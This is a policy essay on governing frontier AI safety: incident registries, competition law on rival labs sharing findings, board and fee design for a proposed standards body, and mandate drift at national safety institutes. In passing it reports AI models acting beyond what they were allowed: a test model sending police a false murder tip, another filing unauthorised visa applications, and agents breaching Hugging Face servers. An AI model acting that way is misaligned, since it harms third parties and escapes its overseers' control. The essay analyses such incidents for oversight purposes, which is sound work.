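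The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, written after a year of sharing, reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and security flaws and improved their systems as a result. The Forum doesn't say how many reports or fixes there were, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the channel. It wants to include other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. In May, the channel still connected only the Forum's six members. Hugging Face, the victim in July, wasn't part of it. The agreement would be a good basis for warning other developers, but a registry also has to reach victims and set deadlines.

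In an October 2026 letter, scientists called for a registry of incidents and for containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model inside its test environment. The two belong together because, without a standard, each laboratory can read about an incident such as the Hugging Face breach and decide that its own servers are fine. In response to that breach, a standard could forbid isolated tests from sharing any server that can reach the internet and require monitoring of every test in which a model can use tools.

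The US government has gone further, at least in its language. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. On 10 October it told the industry to report out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip. The company had taken more than two months to tell the police.

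Another Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. This is still an incident under the definitions above because nobody had authorised the model to apply for visas, but it belongs near the bottom of any severity scale.

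The Force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News found no mention of how it would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report. A week later, Clayton was still only considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). The Force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

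When the Force met the companies on 3 December, they agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. The milestones CNA listed did not include a rule on incident reports. Companies had therefore been ordered to report incidents, but had no public definition of what to report or how quickly.

Clayton's view that developers are responsible for what their agents do is fair to victims, who should not have to bear the losses from someone else's experiment. But the Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. A coordinating body could reduce this conflict by punishing late or misleading reports and promising not to use a prompt, honest report of a near miss against the company that sent it. The promise shouldn't cover incidents with victims, who need to be able to claim compensation.

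Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026) that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and pay little attention to how several organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Preparing a joint response is also a public good, so companies do too little of it.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action and what they would do. The authority would look for gaps and run exercises. Mengesha borrows from nuclear safety, where countries share a scale for classifying accidents, and from public health, where international rules set time limits for reporting outbreaks.

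OpenAI now has a rule that could go into such a registry. If staff receive an alert of the highest severity and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both filed plans before July, each would at least have known whom to call. Mengesha admits that organisations may file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, and that people may mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems, such as a plan that lists a contact who has left the company.

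### What competition law allows

Rivals who discuss their work risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the main rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two ways courts apply it. Some agreements, such as price-fixing or a bare promise to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts don't consider whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

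Sharing a safety finding is fairly easy to defend under competition law. If OpenAI tells Google about a flaw in a package server, both can fix it, and each still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI incident reports, but says it probably would not cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates.

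An agreement to hold back models for three months is much harder to defend, because customers would lose the better or cheaper product that competition might have brought them. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap work would endanger the public. The Court did not accept the argument that competition itself was the danger, and companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar one. They might reply that an uncontrolled AI system is far more dangerous than a badly designed bridge, but the 1978 ruling gives them little reason to expect a court to weigh one danger against the other.

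Companies could coordinate on pace, as Amodei proposes, by agreeing on safety checks that a model must pass at a given capability, on how much computing power to use in training, or on how far to let AI systems improve other AI systems. Holland & Knight thinks each kind of agreement raises its own competition questions. A company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic did with its next flagship model, runs much less risk of breaking competition law. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, developers would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with one another.

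Companies that slow down separately can still be sued. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, and similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. But a plaintiff can easily quote a company's public statements supporting a rival's call to slow down.

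An incident report can contain both findings and plans. It might include "We have stopped the affected test," which is safety information, and "We have delayed our next model until March," from which competitors could learn how long they have before they need to respond. The body's staff should remove statements like the second before they circulate a report. Mengesha's registry calls for the same caution, since a company's plan to stop training after a certain event is also information about its future output. Companies should file such plans with the authority, which should tell others only what they need in an emergency.

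### Protection for joint research and standards

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives cooperating companies some protection under competition law. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to genuine joint research ventures, and to standards organisations when they develop voluntary standards. A successful plaintiff can normally recover three times its losses under US competition law, but only its actual losses if the venture or standards organisation notified the authorities in time.

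The Act's definition of joint research includes exchanging and analysing research information, so a shared research fund or a registry of technical findings has a reasonable claim to protection. The Act does not protect price-fixing or dividing up markets, or exchanges about prices or sales that the research doesn't require. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial and does not think it settles the problem of a joint slowdown.

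SAFA, the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, might not qualify as a standards organisation under the Act. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance different interests, reach decisions by consensus and allow appeals, but SAFA's three founders would be writing standards for their competitors. Even if SAFA qualified, the Act would protect the organisation but not the companies taking part in it.

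Excluding other developers creates another risk. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it. The coordinating body should therefore send urgent warnings to every developer that could have the same flaw, including those that don't pay for membership.

### The dispute over a waiver

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver for the three to talk about it. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, which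 existing law mostly allows, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Critics fear that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez has a commercial interest, but that doesn't weaken his complaint. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving his personal opinion, but three weeks later he became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

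The opposite worry is that companies will keep quiet about dangers because their lawyers can't tell them what they can legally share. They have less official guidance than they used to, because the US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The authorities asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one by July. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested in September that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation, and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

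Most of the competition experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panellists, who might have been expected to favour the companies' request, so their opposition carries some weight.

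Sharing incident reports does not seem to require an antitrust exemption. The body could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The request would include the report form, the list of permitted uses, the ban on discussing release dates and the rule that non-members receive urgent warnings. The letter would not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. A joint pause is different, and companies that want one should ask Congress to require it.

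## Who sits on the board, who votes and who pays

Competition authorities, smaller developers and the public would all trust a safety body more if the companies it tests didn't control it. But a company can gain control without winning a board vote. Suppose the body finds that a member's new model can take over a company network, and the member objects to publication. If the companies hold enough seats to dismiss the director, the director will hesitate to publish. If that member pays half the budget, everyone whose salary depends on the money will hesitate too. And if the companies set the tests, they may have chosen one too easy to reveal the capability.

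The founders therefore have to decide who appoints the board and the director, approves the budget, admits members, sets the tests and publishes over a member's objection. Three older institutions, from finance, nuclear power and physics, settled these questions very differently.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses people who sell securities, watches for market manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on the board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms, so the largest can't fill them all.

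These rules would achieve much less without the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that objects to a decision can't resign and keep selling shares to the public. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit.

Even so, critics consider FINRA too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, recounts Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year it gave the label to none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities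 litigation firms, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it is still hard to believe that no firm deserved the label.

A majority of public governors can also become less independent over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. For example, a public governor might take consulting work from a brokerage. The board would formally keep its public majority, but its priorities would move towards the industry's.

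### INPO

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. All US operators of commercial nuclear plants belong to it. About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other operators visit each plant, watch people work and grade what they see. INPO gives the operator its grade in confidence, but it has also shown chief executives one another's grades at a private annual meeting, which is probably embarrassing for the one with the lowest grade.

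The nuclear industry pays INPO's costs and industry executives sit on its board, so INPO seems to lack independence from the companies it grades. Its grades matter partly because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, takes them into account when it sets premiums.

INPO's judgements also matter because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the operator for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO then told the company that senior managers had failed, and the company's top executives left the following year.

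Confidential grading encourages nuclear plant operators to be candid, but it keeps the findings from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. A coordinating body for AI safety could likewise keep reports of near misses confidential, but it could not keep its evaluations secret if its mandate required it to publish a summary of every result.

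Two conditions that helped INPO are missing in frontier AI. In 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without either company losing a customer. Federal law also makes reactor operators share the cost of a severe accident once the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no US law makes Google help pay for the damage when OpenAI's agents break into someone's servers.

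### CERN

Governments run CERN, and no company has a vote. Under its founding convention, each member state can send two delegates to the governing council but has only one vote. Contributions are based on national income, averaged over three years, and the council can set a ceiling on what any state pays. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the total and has the same vote as Estonia. Two-thirds of all member states must agree to appoint a director-general, and all of them must agree to admit a new state.

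A member that pays a large share accepts this because its physicists get to use CERN's shared accelerators. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. No regulator backs CERN, but a treaty binds its members, and access to the accelerators gives them a reason to stay.

A safety body has no such machine to offer the leading developers, which already own far more computing power than it could buy. CERN's voting rule would suit member governments and universities better than member companies, but separating votes from payments is worth copying for all three.

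| | FINRA | INPO | CERN | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Public and industry governors, with a public majority | Industry executives | Member states, one vote each | Undecided |
| Who pays | Brokerages | Nuclear operators | States, by national income | Probably the founding companies |
| What stands behind it | The SEC | The nuclear regulator and an insurer | A treaty | No government body |
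| What a member loses by leaving | The right to deal with the public | Its standing with the insurer and regulator | Its scientists' place in a shared laboratory | Nothing known |

### The missing regulator

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic based SAFA, their planned standards body, on FINRA, but SAFA would have no government supervisor. Government supervision is the part of FINRA they most need to copy, and the hardest to copy. Kahn notes that the SEC, which oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. In July the White House was reviewing a plan to put the AI body under the SEC as well. The SEC knows how to supervise a regulator, but it would have to learn about cyberattacks and pathogens. An agency that already had this expertise would probably need a new law giving it the authority to supervise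 the body.

The US government had shown little interest in running such a body itself. Both models it was considering in September left the work to industry, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026).

In early December the nearest substitute for a coordinating body was the administration's voluntary accord. CNA reported that its signatories, which include Meta, will aim to have independent committees of their own boards review compliance by 31 January 2027. Such a committee can ask hard questions, but it answers to the company's board and can't compare one company with another. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

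A coordinating body that measures risks but doesn't license or fine anyone needs less from a regulator than FINRA does, so INPO is the closer precedent. The body would still need an authority that could put pressure on a developer that refused to cooperate, for instance by sending its own inspectors. The founders can't create that authority, but they can write a charter that requires the body to open its records to any agency Congress later puts in charge, so that the companies can't renegotiate access once Congress acts.

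### A board of twelve

Suppose a board has 12 members, four of them from companies, and changing the mandate takes eight votes. The company members can't block a change by themselves, because the other eight can pass it. If one of those eight joins them, only seven votes remain and the change fails. In general, when a board of *N* members needs *q* votes to act, *N* − *q* + 1 members can block it, which is five in this example.

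The fifth member doesn't have to agree with the companies. If a change needs eight votes however many people attend, an independent member who abstains, falls ill or resigns has the same effect as one who votes against it. Suppose each of the eight independent members has a 10 per cent chance of being absent or siding with the companies, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. So although the charter gives the companies no veto, they would in effect have one more often than not.

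It would be better to keep the threshold at eight votes and appoint a substitute for each independent member in advance. If the threshold were lowered to seven, the companies would need two allies, and the chance of a block would fall to about 19 per cent. But seven of 12 is a bare majority, which is too few for a document that is supposed to be hard to change.

Hassabis favours a mostly independent board, with winners of the Turing Award in computing alongside people from industry, government and open-source development, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He is vaguer in his own essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he asks for a board that "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives. A board of 12 with two of each would fit that description and leave the companies with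 up to eight seats, enough to change the mandate whenever they liked.

Someone also has to decide what counts as "independent". Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British public research agency, when he took a job at Anthropic. He then resigned as chair, and *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards against a conflict of interest lasted five days. Members of Parliament wanted to know how the arrangement had been approved. The US government went to the other extreme when choosing a director for its AI testing centre. Kahn reports that it replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

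Board members, like evaluators, need a cooling-off period of perhaps a year or two after leaving a developer, and should have sold their shares. The charter should also bar anyone with a current job or consulting contract at a developer. The body should check again every year, since members can form new ties to developers after they are appointed.

Choosing the first director is a special problem because founders usually do it before an independent board exists. ETV Bharat reported that SAFA's founders had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg among others under discussion for senior posts. Any of them might be good at the job, but they would owe their appointment to three companies whose models SAFA's standards would cover. The founders could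 appoint an interim director for one year and leave the permanent appointment to the full board.

The following division of powers would fit the board of 12. It is an illustration, and founders could reasonably change the details.

| Power | Who decides | What the companies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the board | An outside panel chooses the eight other members | Elect their own four |
| Appointing or dismissing the director | The board, with at least five of the eight other members in favour | Vote, without a veto |
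| Approving the budget | The board, for three years at a time | Vote on the total, but not on money for a particular test |
| Admitting members | Staff, using published criteria | Comment, but not vote on a competitor |
| Setting tests | Scientific staff | Point out mistakes |
| Publishing over an objection | The director, after outside reviewers rule on redactions | Ask for redactions and appeal |

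The companies would still have plenty of influence under this arrangement, because they know more about their models than anyone else. A sensible scientist will listen when they say that a test is broken.

### Dividing the bill

A fair fee might follow each developer's revenue from AI. Suppose that under such a formula four companies owe 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of the budget, but the charter forbids anyone to pay more than 40 per cent. The largest payer's share falls by 10 points, and the other three have to cover the difference. Together they owed 50 per cent and now owe 60, so each of their shares grows by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2. With a budget of $200 million, the bills look like this:

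| Company | Share before the ceiling | Share after it | Bill | Bill if A leaves and the others replace its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | $80m | – |
| B | 30% | 36% | $72m | $80m |
| C | 15% | 18% | $36m | $80m |
| D | 5% | 6% | $12m | $40m |

If A withdraws and the others pay the same as before, the body loses 40 per cent of its income and has $120 million left. A reserve of $80 million would cover the gap for a year. Without the ceiling, A would have paid $100 million and the body would have needed a reserve of that size. Setting aside a tenth of the budget each year would build the $80 million in four years, but until then the reserve would be too small to cover a full year without A.

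A notice period would protect the body sooner. If A had to keep paying for six months after announcing its departure, the reserve would need to cover only the other six months of that year, or $40 million. Under CERN's convention, a state's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year.

Asking the remaining members to make up the difference works badly. The last column applies the same 40 per cent ceiling to three companies. B and C both reach it, and D has to pay the rest, which more than triples its bill. If B also left, the two remaining companies could cover only 80 per cent of the budget. A 40 per cent ceiling therefore requires at least three payers, and in practice several more.

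The ceiling protects the body from depending on A, but it also gives A, the richest company, a discount and raises its smaller rivals' payments by 20 per cent. The body could keep D's share at 5 per cent by dividing A's excess between B and C, which would then pay about 36.7 and 18.3 per cent. Votes should not be allocated in proportion to payments, because A and B would then control 76 per cent of the vote and could pass any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

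If A left, the body would also lose access to A's unreleased models. A reserve could pay the body's staff, but it couldn't replace that access. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want each developer to commit money and model access for several years in the same agreement, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the developer uses internally and never releases.

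They also want to separate the money by purpose. Industry would pay for shared testing infrastructure, only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This protects better than a ceiling on fees, because a company's money never reaches the people who decide what counts as a pass. Neutral funders could also afford their share, since writing a specification takes experts and meetings but relatively little computing power. If it cost $10 million of the $200 million, a few governments or foundations could cover it.

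Neutral funding may be hard to find, though. Some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Governments have interests too. Marcus points out in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that the US government has been considering taking a stake in AI companies. Relying on several small contributors with different interests would be safer than relying on a single, supposedly neutral one.

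### The dispute over industry control

Hassabis argues for industry money on practical grounds. He wrote that funding would have to be substantial to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, and would probably come mostly from industry. The US government's testing centre has only $10 million a year, which supports his argument. Kahn adds that a plan which costs taxpayers nothing and keeps the government at a distance was the kind most likely to win over the Trump administration. Hassabis is not a disinterested party, because he still chairs Google DeepMind, though he stopped running Google's AI work in August, The National reported.

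Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. The comparison is strongest for private evaluators that compete for a developer's business. A bond issuer could take its fee to another agency, but a developer would have no alternative if a single body tested everyone. Companies could still put slower pressure on that body through its budget and board, so the fee formula and voting rules matter. Hassabis's independent board members would help, but they wouldn't be enough if one company could cut the budget by half.

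Smaller developers fear that the leading firms will write rules no one else can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the three big laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process.

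Hassabis proposes exempting every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. That removes most of the burden from small companies, but, as with SAFA, whoever chooses the benchmarks decides which competitors face testing. A startup's model could score high enough to cross the threshold, and the startup would then face the same procedure as Google. Board members from companies should have no vote on where the threshold is set.

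Rules can also favour the leading laboratories without mentioning size. Under Hassabis's plan, laboratories would help fix serious weaknesses that appear after release. Developers of open-weight models can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models. There may be good reasons for such a ban in some cases, but the body should have to argue for it openly. An open-source representative on the board would at least notice when a proposed rule had this effect.

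Meta rejects a common body. Zuckerberg argued in September that every laboratory already has good reason to build safe models, because users will avoid agents that don't follow instructions and courts will hold companies liable for harm. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had delayed its Muse model several months for safety and security work, without asking its competitors to do the same. Zuckerberg also wants a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that he advised President Trump against the standards body.

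He is right that a company can act alone, and more evaluators would make it harder for any single body to dominate the field. But competition and liability protect outsiders poorly. Customers punish a product that harms them, but they have much less reason to punish one that helps a stranger attack a hospital. Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but usually years later and only if the victims can show where the harm came from. Meta, for example, recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). That payment comes after the children have grown up, and a bad enough AI accident could cost more than any company can pay.

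Zuckerberg's position has also become useful to people suing his competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that plaintiffs now make the same argument against four of them. If one leading company says it can act safely without coordination, the others will find it harder to persuade a court that they need to coordinate. Meta has nevertheless signed the White House accord, which includes external auditors and board committees, so it seems to object more to answering to a common body than to outside checks.

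Other critics think an industry body would be too weak. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised self-policing by the laboratories, Stan reported. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. These objections apply fully to SAFA but are weaker against Hassabis's original plan, under which a federal supervisor could overrule the body and a frontier model would eventually have to pass its tests before being sold in the United States. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called the FINRA model excellent, provided the body is transparent and independent.

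Hassabis would eventually make the tests compulsory, once they had proved "effective and robust", but in his essay he gives no date and doesn't say who would judge. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio understands the practical argument for a voluntary start but wants a clear and precise path to compulsory rules. If the board of 12 were the judge and needed eight votes, the four company members and one ally could keep the tests voluntary indefinitely. The charter should therefore set a date, perhaps two years after the first tests, for an outside panel to report to Congress on whether the tests are good enough to be required by law.

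## Keeping the mandate from drifting

Making the tests compulsory would achieve little if the body had moved on to other work. *Mandate drift* is the gradual movement of an organisation's work away from its founding purpose. Suppose a body shifts 5 per cent of its remaining safety work to other tasks each year. Few people would call that a change of purpose, but after ten years only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) of the original work is left. A board that compares each annual plan with the previous one will never see a large change, so it should compare each plan with the founding mandate.

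### How the work moves

New money often comes with new tasks. For example, a foundation might offer $5 million for a study of AI in schools, and the body might hire eight people to do it. When the grant ends, the director would look for another education project to avoid dismissing them. Governments also change their priorities after an election, and a body inside a ministry has to follow. Researchers prefer working on a new problem to running an old test for the fourth time.

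Public controversy also brings work, because ministers and journalists respond to a chatbot scandal by calling the organisation with "AI" in its name, whether or not it has relevant expertise. New participants bring their own topics, and Adan and colleagues warned that the International Network could suffer "scope creep" if it admitted too many observers.

Drift is harder to notice when easy measures replace important ones. A team can count how often a model takes over a simulated network, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model is to escaping human control. The countable results fill the annual report, and the team that produced them gets the next budget. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members had not settled by early 2026 whether evaluators should use *risk models*, which are theories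 of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Tests on public benchmarks often lack such a theory and can still be useful, but a safety body that never asks for one may end up measuring whatever is convenient.

### Three renamings

Three government bodies have changed their names since the start of 2025. A name change is too sudden and public to count as drift, but comparing their work before and after shows how much of a mandate can change in practice.

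When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 goal, unless the institute had never done much about social harms and Kyle was changing the stated aim to match its work.

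Kyle (2025) gave Parliament his reasons ten days later. He wrote that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. He also kept in scope the possibility that the models themselves could cause harm, not only people misusing them.

The AI Security Institute's research programme is much broader than its name suggests. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, but five months later it also launched the Alignment Project, which has little to do with ordinary crime. It still lists alignment and control among its research, and *Science* has published its study of how chatbots persuade people.

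The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Besides making voluntary agreements and running tests, the centre would look for backdoors in rival countries' systems, assess "the state of international AI competition" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

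Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign that innovation, speed and competitiveness now came before long-term risk and public accountability. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing despite the change. MacKenzie was right that the testing would go on, but Carvao's reading fits the newer projects better. One NIST initiative on AI agents lists industry-led standards and American leadership first among its aims, and under another arrangement the centre supports evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

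The American centre was renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump decided in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", as the Hindustan Times reports in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The mandate on the NIST website opens with the 2025 wording, but with "AI" changed to "SI". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, so the mandate, if read literally, might not cover any existing system.

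The centre is still publishing its methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Uplift* is what a model adds to what a person could do without it, so the guide is still recognisably about safety.

Control of the centre changed more than its written mandate did. CNA reported in October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it. A White House official said its leadership was moved closer because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn said it is unclear what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and also hire outsiders. Without a clear purpose for its testing, a body will find it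 hard to refuse new tasks.

The quietest change was at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When it launched in November 2024, it aimed to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, along with a first joint test and a statement on risk assessment, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*.

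The members gave different reasons for the new direction. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* cited long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and argued that public trust would help people adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the United States took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". Measurement suits governments that disagree about safety, because each can use the results for its own purposes.

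The Network's work now focuses more on testing methods. In early 2026 it published eight areas of consensus, all about how to run or report a test, with none addressing a particular danger. Its July guide is for outside evaluators who support "trusted adoption" of AI. Good methods help safety testers as much as anyone, but a government could follow all of this advice without ever testing for anything dangerous.

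| | UK institute | US institute | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Explore all the risks, including social harms | Advance AI safety | Cooperate on AI safety |
| Reason for the change | Focus on risks to security | Free innovators from limits while protecting national security | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI (British account) |
| Work that continued | Model tests, safeguards, alignment, control | Voluntary agreements, tests for cyber and biological risks | Shared methods of testing |
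| Work added | Criminal misuse | Rival countries' AI, international competition | Guidance for outside evaluators |
| What receded | Bias | Safety as the stated aim | Particular dangers |

This table was possible only because the three bodies published their aims and some of their work. The US institute also had a consortium of about 280 organisations, which NIST renamed and reorganised in May 2026. NIST says the consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much its work changed. NIST did ask existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes, which is good practice because each member at least has to notice them.

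### Remedies and their weaknesses

The founders can start with a closed list of functions, which forbids anything it doesn't mention. Such a list is easy to write and gives the director a polite reason to refuse a minister's request. But people can interpret its terms broadly, and they will read "severe risks" very broadly when a funder is interested in a topic.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a useful rule that its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same rule for reports on AI, to protect their scientific credibility and keep them out of international politics. Under this rule, a safety body could report that hospitals need about 60 days to install a security fix, but it couldn't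 recommend delaying a model by 60 days. The American centre's duty to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation would break the rule, and a foreign government considering such regulation would have reason to distrust the centre's evidence.

A safety body should copy this rule but not the IPCC's approval procedure, in which representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Neutral wording also doesn't make the choice of subject neutral, since studying pathogens and ignoring unemployment is a political choice even if the body never recommends a law.

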